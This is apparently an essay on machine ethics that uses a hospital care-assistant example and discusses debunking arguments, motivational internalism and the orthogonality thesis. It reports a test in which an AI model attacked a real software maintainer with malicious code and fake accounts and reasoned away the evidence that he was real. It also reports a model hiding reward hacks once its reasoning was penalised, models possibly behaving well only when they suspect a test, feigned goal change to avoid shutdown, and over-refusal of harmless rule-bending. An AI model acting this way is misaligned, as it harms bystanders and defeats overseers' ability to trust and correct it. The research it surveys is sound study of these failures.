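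Another of Lazar's experiments looks like a real-life version of the signed form example. The researchers asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority to impose them, in cases where helping would do no harm. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often as they did when the rule deserved respect. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of rule apart. "There is a rule against it" is usually a decent proxy for "it would be wrong to help", and the GPT models seem to have learned the proxy. Lazar attributes this to the training rather than the models' abilities, which is encouraging for feature-tracking in principle, but a hospital that has already bought such a system would still have the problem.

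### How narrow training spreads

Researchers can also study generalisation by training a model on something narrow and seeing what else changes. They have found that a small amount of training on one kind of bad conduct can make a model behave badly in many unrelated areas, which they call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes. Researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely.

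Critics of feature-tracking can cite this as a clear case of a machine going on wrongly, since the engineers supplied examples of one thing and the model learned something much broader that nobody intended. But the effect also counts against seeing the machine as McDowell's outsider. If training a model to give bad medical advice also made it more likely to deceive people, it would seem to have grouped together two things that have little in common apart from being wrong. An outsider who saw no evaluative pattern would have no reason to connect them. Anthropic's experiments found that the effects of training on explained reasons can also spread, in a better direction.

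This reading depends on the measurements being sound, which is in doubt. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that how misaligned a model appears changes substantially when different judges mark the same answers. It also cites evidence that the usual measure does not separate bad values from a general loss of ability, so a model that has only become worse at answering questions might appear to have bad values. The benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, compares each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same type, and reports the model's ability alongside its behaviour.

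The effects of narrow training also spread unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow training could be used to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. So what a model does in a new area depends partly on how it already represented that area. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This suggests that in the hospital example, where two systems scored the same on the first ward but differed on the second, engineers may not be able to get from one system to the other just by changing how fast the model learns. They would probably have to change the examples or start from a different model.

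### A result that would settle it

None of these experiments tests McDowell's claim directly, because every language model in them was trained on an enormous amount of moral talk. A direct test would need a system trained without it. Researchers could train one care assistant only on non-evaluative records, such as test results, movements and transcripts stripped of moral vocabulary, together with the correct verdicts. They could train another on the same cases with ordinary human discussion included, and continue training until both scored equally well on familiar patients. People who knew nothing about the training would then write new cases in which the usual signs no longer indicated what mattered, including kinds of refusal and pressure absent from the data. A panel would agree in advance which decisions were impermissible and leave out cases on which reasonable people differed. Experienced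 nurses would decide the same cases.

If the first system did as well as the nurses, the outsider would have handled new cases correctly, and defenders of feature-tracking would have an answer to McDowell. If it kept failing as the amount of data grew while the second system succeeded, McDowell would be right that extending moral concepts to new cases takes an evaluative outlook, but a machine would have acquired enough of one. Purves and colleagues' pessimism would be justified only if both systems kept failing where the nurses succeeded. Evidence from current models makes failure by both systems look less likely for written cases than it did in 2015. That evidence bears much less on patients whose situations nobody has yet described in words, and a hospital's care assistant would meet such patients every week.

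## How anyone could tell that a machine is ethically reliable

A panel that marks a care assistant's decisions will catch its mistakes only if the panel knows which decisions are permissible. How the panel could know this is the second question that divides the five positions. Defenders of feature-tracking think a hospital can check the machine much as it would check a thermometer, by comparing its results with the right ones and testing what it would do if the patient were different. Their opponents reply that one thermometer can check another because heat acts on both. If truths about reasons act on nothing, as Parfit held, it is harder to explain how the panel could know that its own marks are right.

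### Correct by which standard?

A calculator that shows 13 when you enter 5 + 7 has obviously gone wrong, but only relative to what its designer meant it to compute. As the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, nothing about the calculator as a physical object makes this a malfunction. Even if a wire inside has melted, an eccentric designer might have wanted it to melt at just that point.

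An engineer could likewise know every line of the care assistant's program, and every decision it would make about every possible patient, without knowing which decisions were mistakes. The designer's intentions don't identify the mistakes either. If the manufacturer meant the system to free beds, and it did so by overruling lucid patients, it would be working as intended while choosing impermissible acts.

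A hospital could grade its machines by "shmeasons" instead of reasons. Shmeasons are just like reasons, except that a refusal by a patient over 80 is never a shmeason. Suppose 1,000 lucid patients refuse a drug that might save their lives, and 100 of them are over 80. A system that tracks reasons accepts all 1,000 refusals, while one that tracks shmeasons overrules the 100. Graded by reasons, the first system gets 1,000 cases right and the second gets 900. Grading by shmeasons reverses the scores. Two graders could agree completely about how each system works and what it would do with any possible patient, yet disagree about which standard to use, because the causal and modal facts about the machines don't determine which.

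Naturalists can reply that other natural facts determine which machine is ethically reliable, such as the facts Smith appeals to about what fully informed and rational people would want. But those facts are not about how either machine performs, so naturalists too need a theory of reasons before they can assess either one.

Shmeasons are silly, but to say so is already to judge that a patient's age doesn't cancel her refusal. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, distinguishes judgements that fail because they are false from judgements that are true but use the wrong concept. In football today, an attacker is off-side, roughly, if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a teammate passes. Under the rules of 1866 it was the third-last player. A referee who applied the old rule now might always judge correctly who was off-side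 by that rule, but she would ruin the match. The current rule is the right one for her to use because people enjoy the game it produces, and nobody could discover that by testing her eyesight. Dasgupta argues that even the claim that the world itself favours some concepts over others is irreducibly normative. Dasgupta also doubts that anything is irreducibly normative, and so concludes that nothing is fully objective. A follower of Parfit could accept the argument but hold that some things are irreducibly normative.

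Some rival standards are more tempting than shmeasons. Veras describes a woman called Hero who comes across "ought-lite", a standard that guides conduct just as "ought" does but applies to slightly different acts. You ought-lite not to kill people needlessly or pollute rivers, and you ought-lite to give to charity if you are richer than Hero is. Hero would like to buy a new television, but she feels confused rather than free to do so, because she sees little basis for choosing between the two standards. An engineer might face a similar problem if she found a state inside the care assistant that guided its decisions exactly as a belief about what one ought to do guides a nurse. She couldn't tell from the state's role alone whether it concerned "ought" or "ought-lite".

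### Testing beliefs that could not have been false

The modal tests also need repair before they can assess moral principles. Let *p* be the principle that a patient's understanding counts in favour of respecting her refusal, and suppose that *p*, like other basic moral truths on Parfit's view, is necessary. Then the care assistant's belief that *p*, if it has beliefs, passes the sensitivity test however it came by them:

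1. The belief is sensitive unless, in the closest situations where *p* is false, the system still believes *p* by the same method.
2. Since *p* is necessary, there are no situations where *p* is false.
3. So there are none where *p* is false and the system still believes it.
4. So the belief is sensitive.

The method plays no part in the derivation. A system that settled on *p* by simulating the toss of a coin would pass.

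One could try to rescue the test by allowing impossible suppositions and asking what the system would believe if understanding did *not* count in favour of respect. Parfit asked something like this in the third volume of *On What Matters*, where he complained that evolution would have given people the same normative beliefs whether or not they were true. But if moral truths have no effects, switching them would change nothing in a circuit or a brain. The care assistant would fail this version of the test, and so would the best nurse in the hospital. Everyone passes the original version and fails this one, so neither helps us choose between the assistant and the nurse.

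Modal safety is easier to repair. Suppose a belief that *p* counts as safe if *p* is true in nearly all similar situations where the system believes *p* by the same method. A necessary truth passes automatically again. The repair is to count whatever belief the method would have produced, including beliefs other than *p*. If the coin gives *p* on heads and not-*p* on tails, then

share of correct beliefs = (½ × 1) + (½ × 0) = ½,

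and the coin-tossing system fails, as it should.

Even on this test, a program that prints *p* whatever happens would get a perfect share, like the stuck thermometer in the steady water bath, because it would print *p* in every similar situation. The test therefore has to cover other questions that the same method would answer. If an engineer typed *p* into the system along with 199 other principles, the method was to accept what the engineer typed, and the test should measure how many of the 200 are true. If 170 are true, the method is right 85 per cent of the time, but somebody has to know which principles are true to work that out.

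Ordinary tests still work for particular decisions, because they vary the facts about the patient while holding the principles fixed. So a hospital can learn a great deal about whether the care assistant applies its principles consistently, but much less about whether those principles are right.

### Street's coincidence

A human being picks out the 170 true principles. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that if moral truths were independent of our attitudes, people would have no good grounds for trusting such judgements. Her argument begins with natural selection, which she thinks influenced our moral theories indirectly, by shaping basic tendencies they partly rest on, such as putting one's own children before strangers. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, quotes Darwin's speculation that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think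 it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street adds that if we had evolved as lions did, males would tend to feel that killing other males' offspring was called for.

If moral truths cause nothing, they did not influence which tendencies survived. Countless moral outlooks are internally consistent, including those of an ideally coherent Caligula and of someone devoted to counting blades of grass. Street concludes that it would be a striking coincidence if selection had given people the true one. Assuming that it did is like insisting, without evidence, that you have won the New York Lottery.

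Street rejects the assumption that moral truths are independent of us, rather than concluding that nobody knows right from wrong. She holds that moral truths are what follows coherently from a person's deepest practical commitments. Although this makes human moral knowledge easier to explain, it doesn't make a machine easier to certify, because a perfectly consistent care assistant that valued only freeing up beds might be right about what follows from its own commitments. A hospital that accepted Street's view would have to test the machine against the commitments of patients and staff, and decide what to do when those conflict.

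### The despot's clock and the hypnotist

Parfit replied in the second volume of *On What Matters* (page 533) by imagining a whimsical despot who demands that we show that a clock is telling the correct time, without assuming anything about what the correct time is. We can't, but this doesn't show that the clock is wrong. Similarly, we can't show that selection led people to true normative beliefs without assuming that some normative beliefs are true. If we may assume this, we can point out that pain is bad and that selection led people to think so.

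Street calls this trivially question-begging. The clock story does show that failing the despot's demand is no evidence against the clock's accuracy, but it is no evidence for it either, since a clock that is an hour slow would fail too.

Chappell defends Parfit against the lottery comparison. We should think a given ticket will probably lose because we know that a chance process picks the winner and gives every ticket the same odds. No chance process picked the moral truth, so we need not think the view that pain is good is as likely as the view that pain is bad. Chappell also compares Street's doubts with doubts about induction. Someone could consistently take every past sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow, and no neutral argument could change his mind, yet few people lose confidence in induction because of him.

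But Chappell thinks Parfit shouldn't have conceded that an evolutionary origin would count against normative beliefs. If Parfit sets aside all his moral assumptions, he has no idea what is true, so he has no basis for saying that selection would lead people astray. If he keeps them, he can see that people do believe in kindness and cooperation, so whatever produced those beliefs didn't lead them astray on those points.

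Parfit answered with a thought experiment in his third volume (page 287). Suppose you think incest between siblings is wrong, then discover that you think so only because a hypnotist tossed a coin to decide what you should believe. If the coin had landed the other way, you would think there was nothing wrong with it. Parfit said that you could not then justifiably assume that your belief was true. Chappell responds that you could never just assume it. You have to look for a good justification, and whether there is one doesn't depend on the hypnotist.

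Chappell is right about beliefs for which people can find further support. The hypnotist story is more troubling when a belief simply seems true, without further support, because the coin then explains why it seems true. But the story gives Parfit no way to single out evolution. He complained that people don't yet know enough about other possible causes to assume those causes were unconnected with the truth, but he needed to explain how any natural cause could be connected with truths that have no effects.

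Chappell holds that a fitting psychology is enough, whatever its origin. An agent with such a psychology sees the same consideration at work in cases that look different, and notices when a small difference between similar cases should change the verdict, so she does more than parrot the claim that slavery is wrong. She may have been lucky to acquire this psychology, but once she has it, it is no accident that she gets things right. Chappell admits that there is no neutral test for whether a psychology is fitting, and that all anyone can do is resolve the conflicts among their own beliefs in the way that seems most plausible overall and hope the result is right.

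This view explains what would make a machine reliable, but someone who has to approve one also needs a way to tell whether it is. Chappell suggests that we could be reasonably confident in aliens' moral judgement, whatever had produced it, if we found that they were sympathetic and cared about the welfare of others, but not if they enjoyed gratuitous torture. A hospital can judge the care assistant in the same way, by watching how it treats people, though how well this works depends on how much of its conduct the hospital sees.

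### From natural selection to training

A version of Street's argument also applies to trained models. Data, reward and the program that learned from them explain a model's outputs about right and wrong. A complete causal history of those outputs would include every rating and adjustment, but if Parfit is right about moral truths, it would not need to include the fact that understanding counts in favour of respecting a refusal. If that omission makes it a coincidence when evolved moral beliefs are true, the same would seem to hold for a model's outputs.

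People choose a model's training data and rewards partly because of what they think is right, whereas natural selection doesn't aim at anything. So it is no coincidence when a model agrees with the people who trained it. Street's original question remains, now about whether those people are right, and there is a new question of whether the rewards they chose match what they meant to reward.

Street contrasts learning something about American history at school with coming to believe it through a hypnotist. A competent teacher is trying to pass on truths, which a stage hypnotist usually isn't. A machine's training can resemble either one. Suppose a hospital discovers that the person who rated every blood transfusion case in its care assistant's training clicked at random. Parfit's hypnotist example suggests that the staff should distrust the assistant's decisions about transfusions, while Chappell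 would have them examine the decisions themselves. They should do both, and not use the assistant for transfusions until they have examined its decisions.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what arguments like Street's mean for alignment, the task of ensuring that AI systems act on appropriate values. They compare a debunked value to the belief of someone who thinks baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she thinks so because she took a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but she has lost her grounds for it. Many debunking arguments have narrower targets than Street's, such as retribution, egoism and favouring one's own species. Dale and Saad don't assume that any of these arguments succeeds. An argument that only lowers our confidence in a value may still affect whether we should build that value into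 a machine.

The most direct risk is that developers who respond badly to debunking arguments will pass their errors on to the system. A less obvious risk is that a capable system will work through the arguments itself, taking into account that people helped choose its values and that people often influence one another's values in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child from a strict religious home who keeps her doubts to herself until she leaves. A system that first encountered a debunking argument after deployment might change its values, so months of good results before that would not show that it would stay reliable.

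Hiding debunking arguments from the system probably wouldn't work, because their premises are scattered through any large body of text, and a system that noticed the gap might infer that someone had something to hide. Training it to accept only the good ones is risky too. A system that learned to discount loyalty to one's own species might go on to discount loyalty to friends and family. Dale and Saad would rather have a system that changes its values too little than one that changes them too much, provided people can correct it later.

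Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI models with deliberately different outlooks, which would act only when most or all of them agreed. To test it, researchers could invent evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral fact. The models would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. The test is sensible, but its designers have to know that the right answer is no. The proposal also assumes that doing nothing is usually safer than acting, which they admit is false in combat or on a motorway. It is often false on a hospital ward too, where the delirious man with pneumonia would go without his antibiotic if the models couldn't agree about him.

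### What a model inherits from its raters

A system trained on human judgements can inherit both their reliability and their errors, and how much it inherits of each depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose five nurses judge whether patients have the capacity to refuse, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of the five are right about a given patient is

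10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

A model that learned to give the majority's verdict would be right about 94 per cent of the time, more often than any of its teachers.

Suppose that in one case in ten all five nurses make the same mistake, perhaps because they take slow speech for confusion, and the other cases are as before. Each nurse is now right 72 per cent of the time, and the majority about 85 per cent. The model still corrects most of the nurses' separate mistakes, but it reproduces every shared one. If the hospital grades the model against the majority's verdicts, the model will score 100 per cent. Hiring more nurses who share the mistake could never raise the model's true accuracy above 90 per cent.

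Debunking arguments are relevant here because a bias that humans got from evolution is probably shared. If people everywhere tend to give too little weight to outsiders, a larger and more varied panel will not cancel the error. Dale and Saad raise a related problem for training on human feedback: most adults have received feedback on their conduct all their lives, yet it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary adult would respond to a debunking argument. Imitating experts would not easily solve the problem, because experts disagree about these arguments.

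A model can sometimes do more than copy the nurses' judgments. The nurses may all say that age is irrelevant to capacity, yet overrule patients over 80 twice as often as younger patients who give the same answers. A model that compared their statements with their decisions could report the conflict, but it could not calculate whether the principle or the pattern of decisions was mistaken.

### How independent a check has to be

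A check is circular if it relies on the judgement in question. Street's challenge seems to demand a check on moral judgement that makes no moral assumptions, and Vavova argues that nobody should accept this demand. The demand depends on the principle that you may keep a belief only if you have an independent reason to think it true. The same principle would undermine trust in the senses. You can test your eyes against your ears, but if you set aside everything you have perceived, you have nothing left to test either with, and no grounds for believing the theory of evolution.

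Vavova prefers a weaker principle, that you must give up a belief if you have good reason to think it mistaken. This puts the burden of proof on Street. To show that selection led people astray, Street has to show that the moral beliefs that were useful to hold differ from the true ones. The obvious evidence is that distrusting people who looked different may have been useful to our ancestors, although discriminating against people because of their race is wrong. But only someone who already knows that such discrimination is wrong can use this evidence. If we may assume nothing about morality, it could be about anything, and we have no reason to think that selection gave us mistaken beliefs about it.

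This is a good defence of human moral judgement as a whole, but it doesn't justify presuming that a machine is reliable. People have to rely on their own moral judgement because they have no other, whereas a hospital can leave decisions to its nurses instead of the care assistant. So it is reasonable to presume that the machine is unreliable until there is evidence otherwise, and to use human judgement as that evidence. This check is not circular, because the nurses' judgement doesn't come from the machine. It would become circular if the hospital checked the care assistant with another model trained on the same ratings, or if the nurses had worked with the care assistant for so long that they had begun to copy it.

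The most useful checks would come from people whose mistakes are likely to have different causes. Patients who speak slowly, and the relatives who understand them, would notice the nurses' shared error at once. Some checks don't depend on disputed moral assumptions. If the care assistant judged that a woman didn't understand what the drug was for, someone can give her more time and ask her to explain it. If she explains it correctly, the assistant was wrong on any theory of reasons.

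All of these checks would miss an error that every nurse, patient and relative shared and that conflicted with nothing else they believed. They would miss it in nurses as well as in the machine, but the machine could repeat it in every hospital that bought the system. That is a good reason to keep the machine's decisions open to correction by people who later recognize the error.

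## Whether recognising a reason leads a system to act on it

The capacity to recognise reasons can make a machine safer only if recognising a reason changes what the machine does. Suppose a nurse tells the care assistant that a patient it took to be confused had only lost her hearing aid. The assistant replies, rightly, that this is a reason to respect the patient's refusal, but then has the staff inject her anyway. Whether recognising a reason would change what a machine does is the third question that divides the five positions. Advocates of reason-weighing machines need the answer to be yes, but defenders of feature-tracking don't, because they judge a system by its decisions and don't mind if it has no moral opinions.

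### Seeing a reason and not caring

Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate people to some degree. On this view, if you sincerely judge that you ought to visit your aunt in hospital, you have some motivation to go, even if you have a stronger desire to stay at home. Externalists think you could make that judgement and have no motivation to go. They say moral judgements usually motivate people because most people also have a separate desire to do the right thing.

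Michael Smith defended a qualified internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that moral judgements motivate people in so far as they are rational, so someone who is deeply depressed might judge that she should do something and feel no motivation to do it. He also argued that externalists misdescribe good people. Suppose a friend convinces you that you have been supporting the wrong party, and you become motivated to vote for the other one. An externalist has to say that your new motive comes from a desire you already had to do whatever is right. Smith thought good people care directly about things like honesty and other people's welfare, and he called caring only about doing "what is right" a fetish. That desire might still be useful in a machine, since engineers could then improve its conduct just by correcting its moral beliefs, but they would first have to give it the desire.

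Psychopaths seem to be a counterexample to internalism, because many of them can say that an act is wrong and still do it without hesitation. Internalists often reply that a psychopath who calls theft wrong is only reporting what other people call wrong, much as an atheist might call a shrine sacred. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders made less of a distinction than other offenders did between moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. This suggests that they don't fully grasp what they are saying when they call something wrong. But in 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that they know right from wrong but don't care.

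More studies of this kind may not settle the dispute, because an internalist can always deny that an unmoved person has made a genuine moral judgement. That reply protects the theory but makes it less useful to a hospital that wants to predict what the care assistant will do. The hospital can see the assistant's answers to moral questions, but it would have to watch how the assistant acts to find out whether those answers express genuine judgements in the internalist's sense.

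Parfit accepted that some agents are unmoved by reasons that apply to them, and that some may be unable to respond to those reasons at all. He thought it still mattered greatly whether they acted wrongly. He also held that a fully rational person who concludes "I should" will act, but this makes acting on reasons part of being fully rational. An engineer who wants to know whether a very capable machine will be rational in that sense can't find out from Parfit's account.

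### A superintelligence that knows better

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro developed, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means the capacity to achieve goals, whatever they are. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. The thesis implies that a very capable machine need not be ethically reliable. Bostrom illustrated it with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasure and pain, except on future Tuesdays.

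An obvious objection is that cleverer people seem to be better at moral thinking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. (Einstein and many of the other scientists who left Germany were Jewish, though, so their intelligence was not the only reason they opposed Hitler.) Müller and Cannon add that even ordinary people can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible. If so, the objection goes, a superintelligence should be able to do the same.

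Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, accepts that a superintelligence could know which final goal is morally adequate and be perfectly able to reconsider its own. But it would usually lack an instrumental reason to change its goal. If my goal is for my football team to win, giving up that goal would make a win less likely, because I might join the other side.

Suppose the care assistant's only final goal is to free beds, and it works out that respecting refusals would be a better goal. It expects to free 500 beds this year if it keeps its goal and 420 if it changes. It compares these figures using its current goal, so it doesn't change. Dung says only that this holds in most situations. If the hospital were about to switch off any system that kept the bad goal, the assistant would free 420 beds by changing and none by refusing to, so changing would serve its current goal better.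 But pretending to change would free even more beds if the hospital didn't find out.

Opponents of the thesis can attack Dung's starting assumption that a system consults its single settled goal before deciding whether to keep that goal. Engineers don't write such a goal into today's models. They reward some outputs and not others, and the result may be a loose collection of tendencies, including moral views that the model picked up from human writing. When these tendencies conflict, a model that reflects on them might keep the ones it can defend, much as people have sometimes reasoned their way out of drives that evolution gave them. Aaronson adds that a machine devoted to making paperclips would need to understand moral philosophy better than any human in order to deceive us, yet would never use that knowledge to question its task. He accepts that this is possible but not that it is obvious.

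This is a good reason not to assume that every capable machine will keep a bad goal. It doesn't refute the thesis, which is only that intelligence and bad goals can go together. Dung also gives tentative reasons to think the thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning. It might, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to reward. A moral view that reduces reward may therefore lose its influence on what the system does, even if the system can still use that view to answer questions.

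### Three claims about capable minds

Some people nevertheless expect capable machines to become moral by thinking hard enough. They need three claims:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Sufficiently capable minds can discover them.
3. Discovering them moves those minds to act accordingly.

Parfit argued at length for the first claim. His view makes the second harder to defend, because if moral truths have no effects, nothing a machine observes has to be evidence of them. Machines now prove difficult theorems even though mathematical truths have no effects either, but a false claim in arithmetic eventually leads to a contradiction, whereas an ideally coherent Caligula never contradicts himself. A machine could learn from human writing what people believe about morality, but it would discover the truth this way only where people are right.

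Internalism alone does not establish the third claim. Even if a moral judgement always brought some motivation, a stronger motive could outweigh it, just as you may want to visit your aunt but want more to stay on a comfortable sofa. Dung considers and rejects an objection to the orthogonality thesis that combines moral realism with internalism.

All three claims also have to be true. Someone might give the first an 80 per cent chance, the second 70 per cent if the first is true, and the third 50 per cent if the first two are true. The chance that all three are true is then 28 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5), which is far too low to rely on.

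A machine could act on moral reasons without any of this, because people had trained it to. So researchers can study the link between judgement and action directly in existing systems, and an accident in July 2026 led them to do so.

### The attack on a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs.

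In the worst run, after the permitted methods failed, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but treats the incident as serious. Anthropic described the deception as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal tests. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* compares the deception with a line from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says that the model should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

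XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that in some runs the test's instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. The mistake made the task much harder to finish honestly, but a person in the same position could have reported that it was impossible.

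### Telling the model that the target was real

During the attack, the model's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. If that was an honest mistake, good evidence that they were real should have led the model to stop. A real person's suffering is about as clear a reason to stop as there could be, so replaying the run with and without that evidence tests the model's reasons-responsiveness.

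Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode from the point where the model was about to submit the code. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. They kept the task and starting point the same and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification.

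It took about four clarifications before most of Mythos 5's answers stated that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's own replays. Explicitly warning the model before the attack that real people could be harmed cut the rate at which it started the attack from 83 per cent to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real.

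| When the replay began | What the researchers added | Started the attack, or did not stop of its own accord |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | Nothing | 83% |
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | A warning that real people could come to harm | 13% |
| During the attack (Anthropic) | Nothing | 98% |
| During the attack (Anthropic) | Evidence that the developers were real | 95% |
| About to submit the code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 16 clarifications | 100% |
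| About to submit the code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 12% |

So Mythos 5 could respond to the reason, and early in the task it usually did. Later, an instruction stopped it far more often than the facts justifying that instruction did. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model was still receptive to the reason, since it recognised it at least when asked, but barely reactive, since it rarely acted on it. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum" and attributes it to the model's own progress notes, which presented the chosen route as already approved.

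A care assistant with the same weakness would be dangerous, and ordinary tests could easily miss the danger because the assistant might judge hundreds of new patients correctly. Suppose it had decided at midnight that a woman lacked capacity, arranged for two nurses to hold her for an injection, and recorded the plan in her notes. If she explained her refusal clearly at one o'clock, it might tell anyone who asked that she was lucid and still go ahead with the injection.

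### Why the answers and the conduct differed

In the replays, the models resemble a psychopath who knows what is wrong and doesn't care, but their answers may not reflect what they thought while working. The answers came from separate runs in which somebody had asked a question, and the question itself may have prompted the thought. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' private written reasoning in the runs where they attacked, and found mentions of harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of those runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the models may have failed to act on the reason because it never occurred to them.

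When the possibility that the maintainer was real did come up, a model often explained it away. Asked whether he was real, Mythos 5 argued in 90 per cent of its answers that he must be simulated because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers now keep. In 34 per cent it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it, although this assumes that attacking him was the intended solution. In 12 per cent it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, whereas random errors would have favoured each conclusion some of the time. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

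The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They also found that the further Mythos 5 went with the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, though it had no new evidence for this. The finding suggests that the model's judgement and conduct were coming back into line, which an internalist could almost welcome, but the model was changing its judgement to suit its conduct. Safety requires it to change its conduct instead.

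Other models showed the gap too. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The models' answers and written reasoning may not show what caused their behaviour. All the replays also concerned cybersecurity, so they are weaker evidence about hospitals.

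The same group also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 per cent or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. If those were their real reasons, GPT-5.5 resembles Kant's shopkeeper, and might attack once the obstacles were gone.

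These figures are not evidence that capability alone makes models more moral. Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and the rate among OpenAI's models rose with capability, perhaps because more capable models overcame more of the obstacles. Rates fell again in Anthropic's later models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the original attack in 0 to 13 per cent of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5.

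Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. If they behaved well because of that suspicion, their reason was that they were being tested, and they would not have that reason in ordinary use.

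### Penalising what a model writes

It would be easier to find out which reasons affect a model's behaviour if its written reasoning were reliable. Google has shown how training can make it less reliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means using a trick to earn the reward without doing the task properly.

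The figures come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

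If the number of hacks rose in step with the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, of which

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

were silent. The number of hacks that the model admitted to would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the silent ones quadrupled. Someone who read the reasoning and counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

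In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, but it shows that the reasons a model states can differ from those it acts on. A hospital could accidentally cause the same problem by penalising the care assistant whenever its notes mentioned the shortage of beds. The assistant might then leave the shortage out of its notes but continue to empty beds.

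Sometimes a model states its reason frankly, but the reason is the wrong one. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report, Zvi quotes the model deciding not to sabotage a piece of software because the model would then become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The choice was right, but the model would no longer have this reason for it if nobody was going to write the paper.

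### Acting on reasons as it sees them

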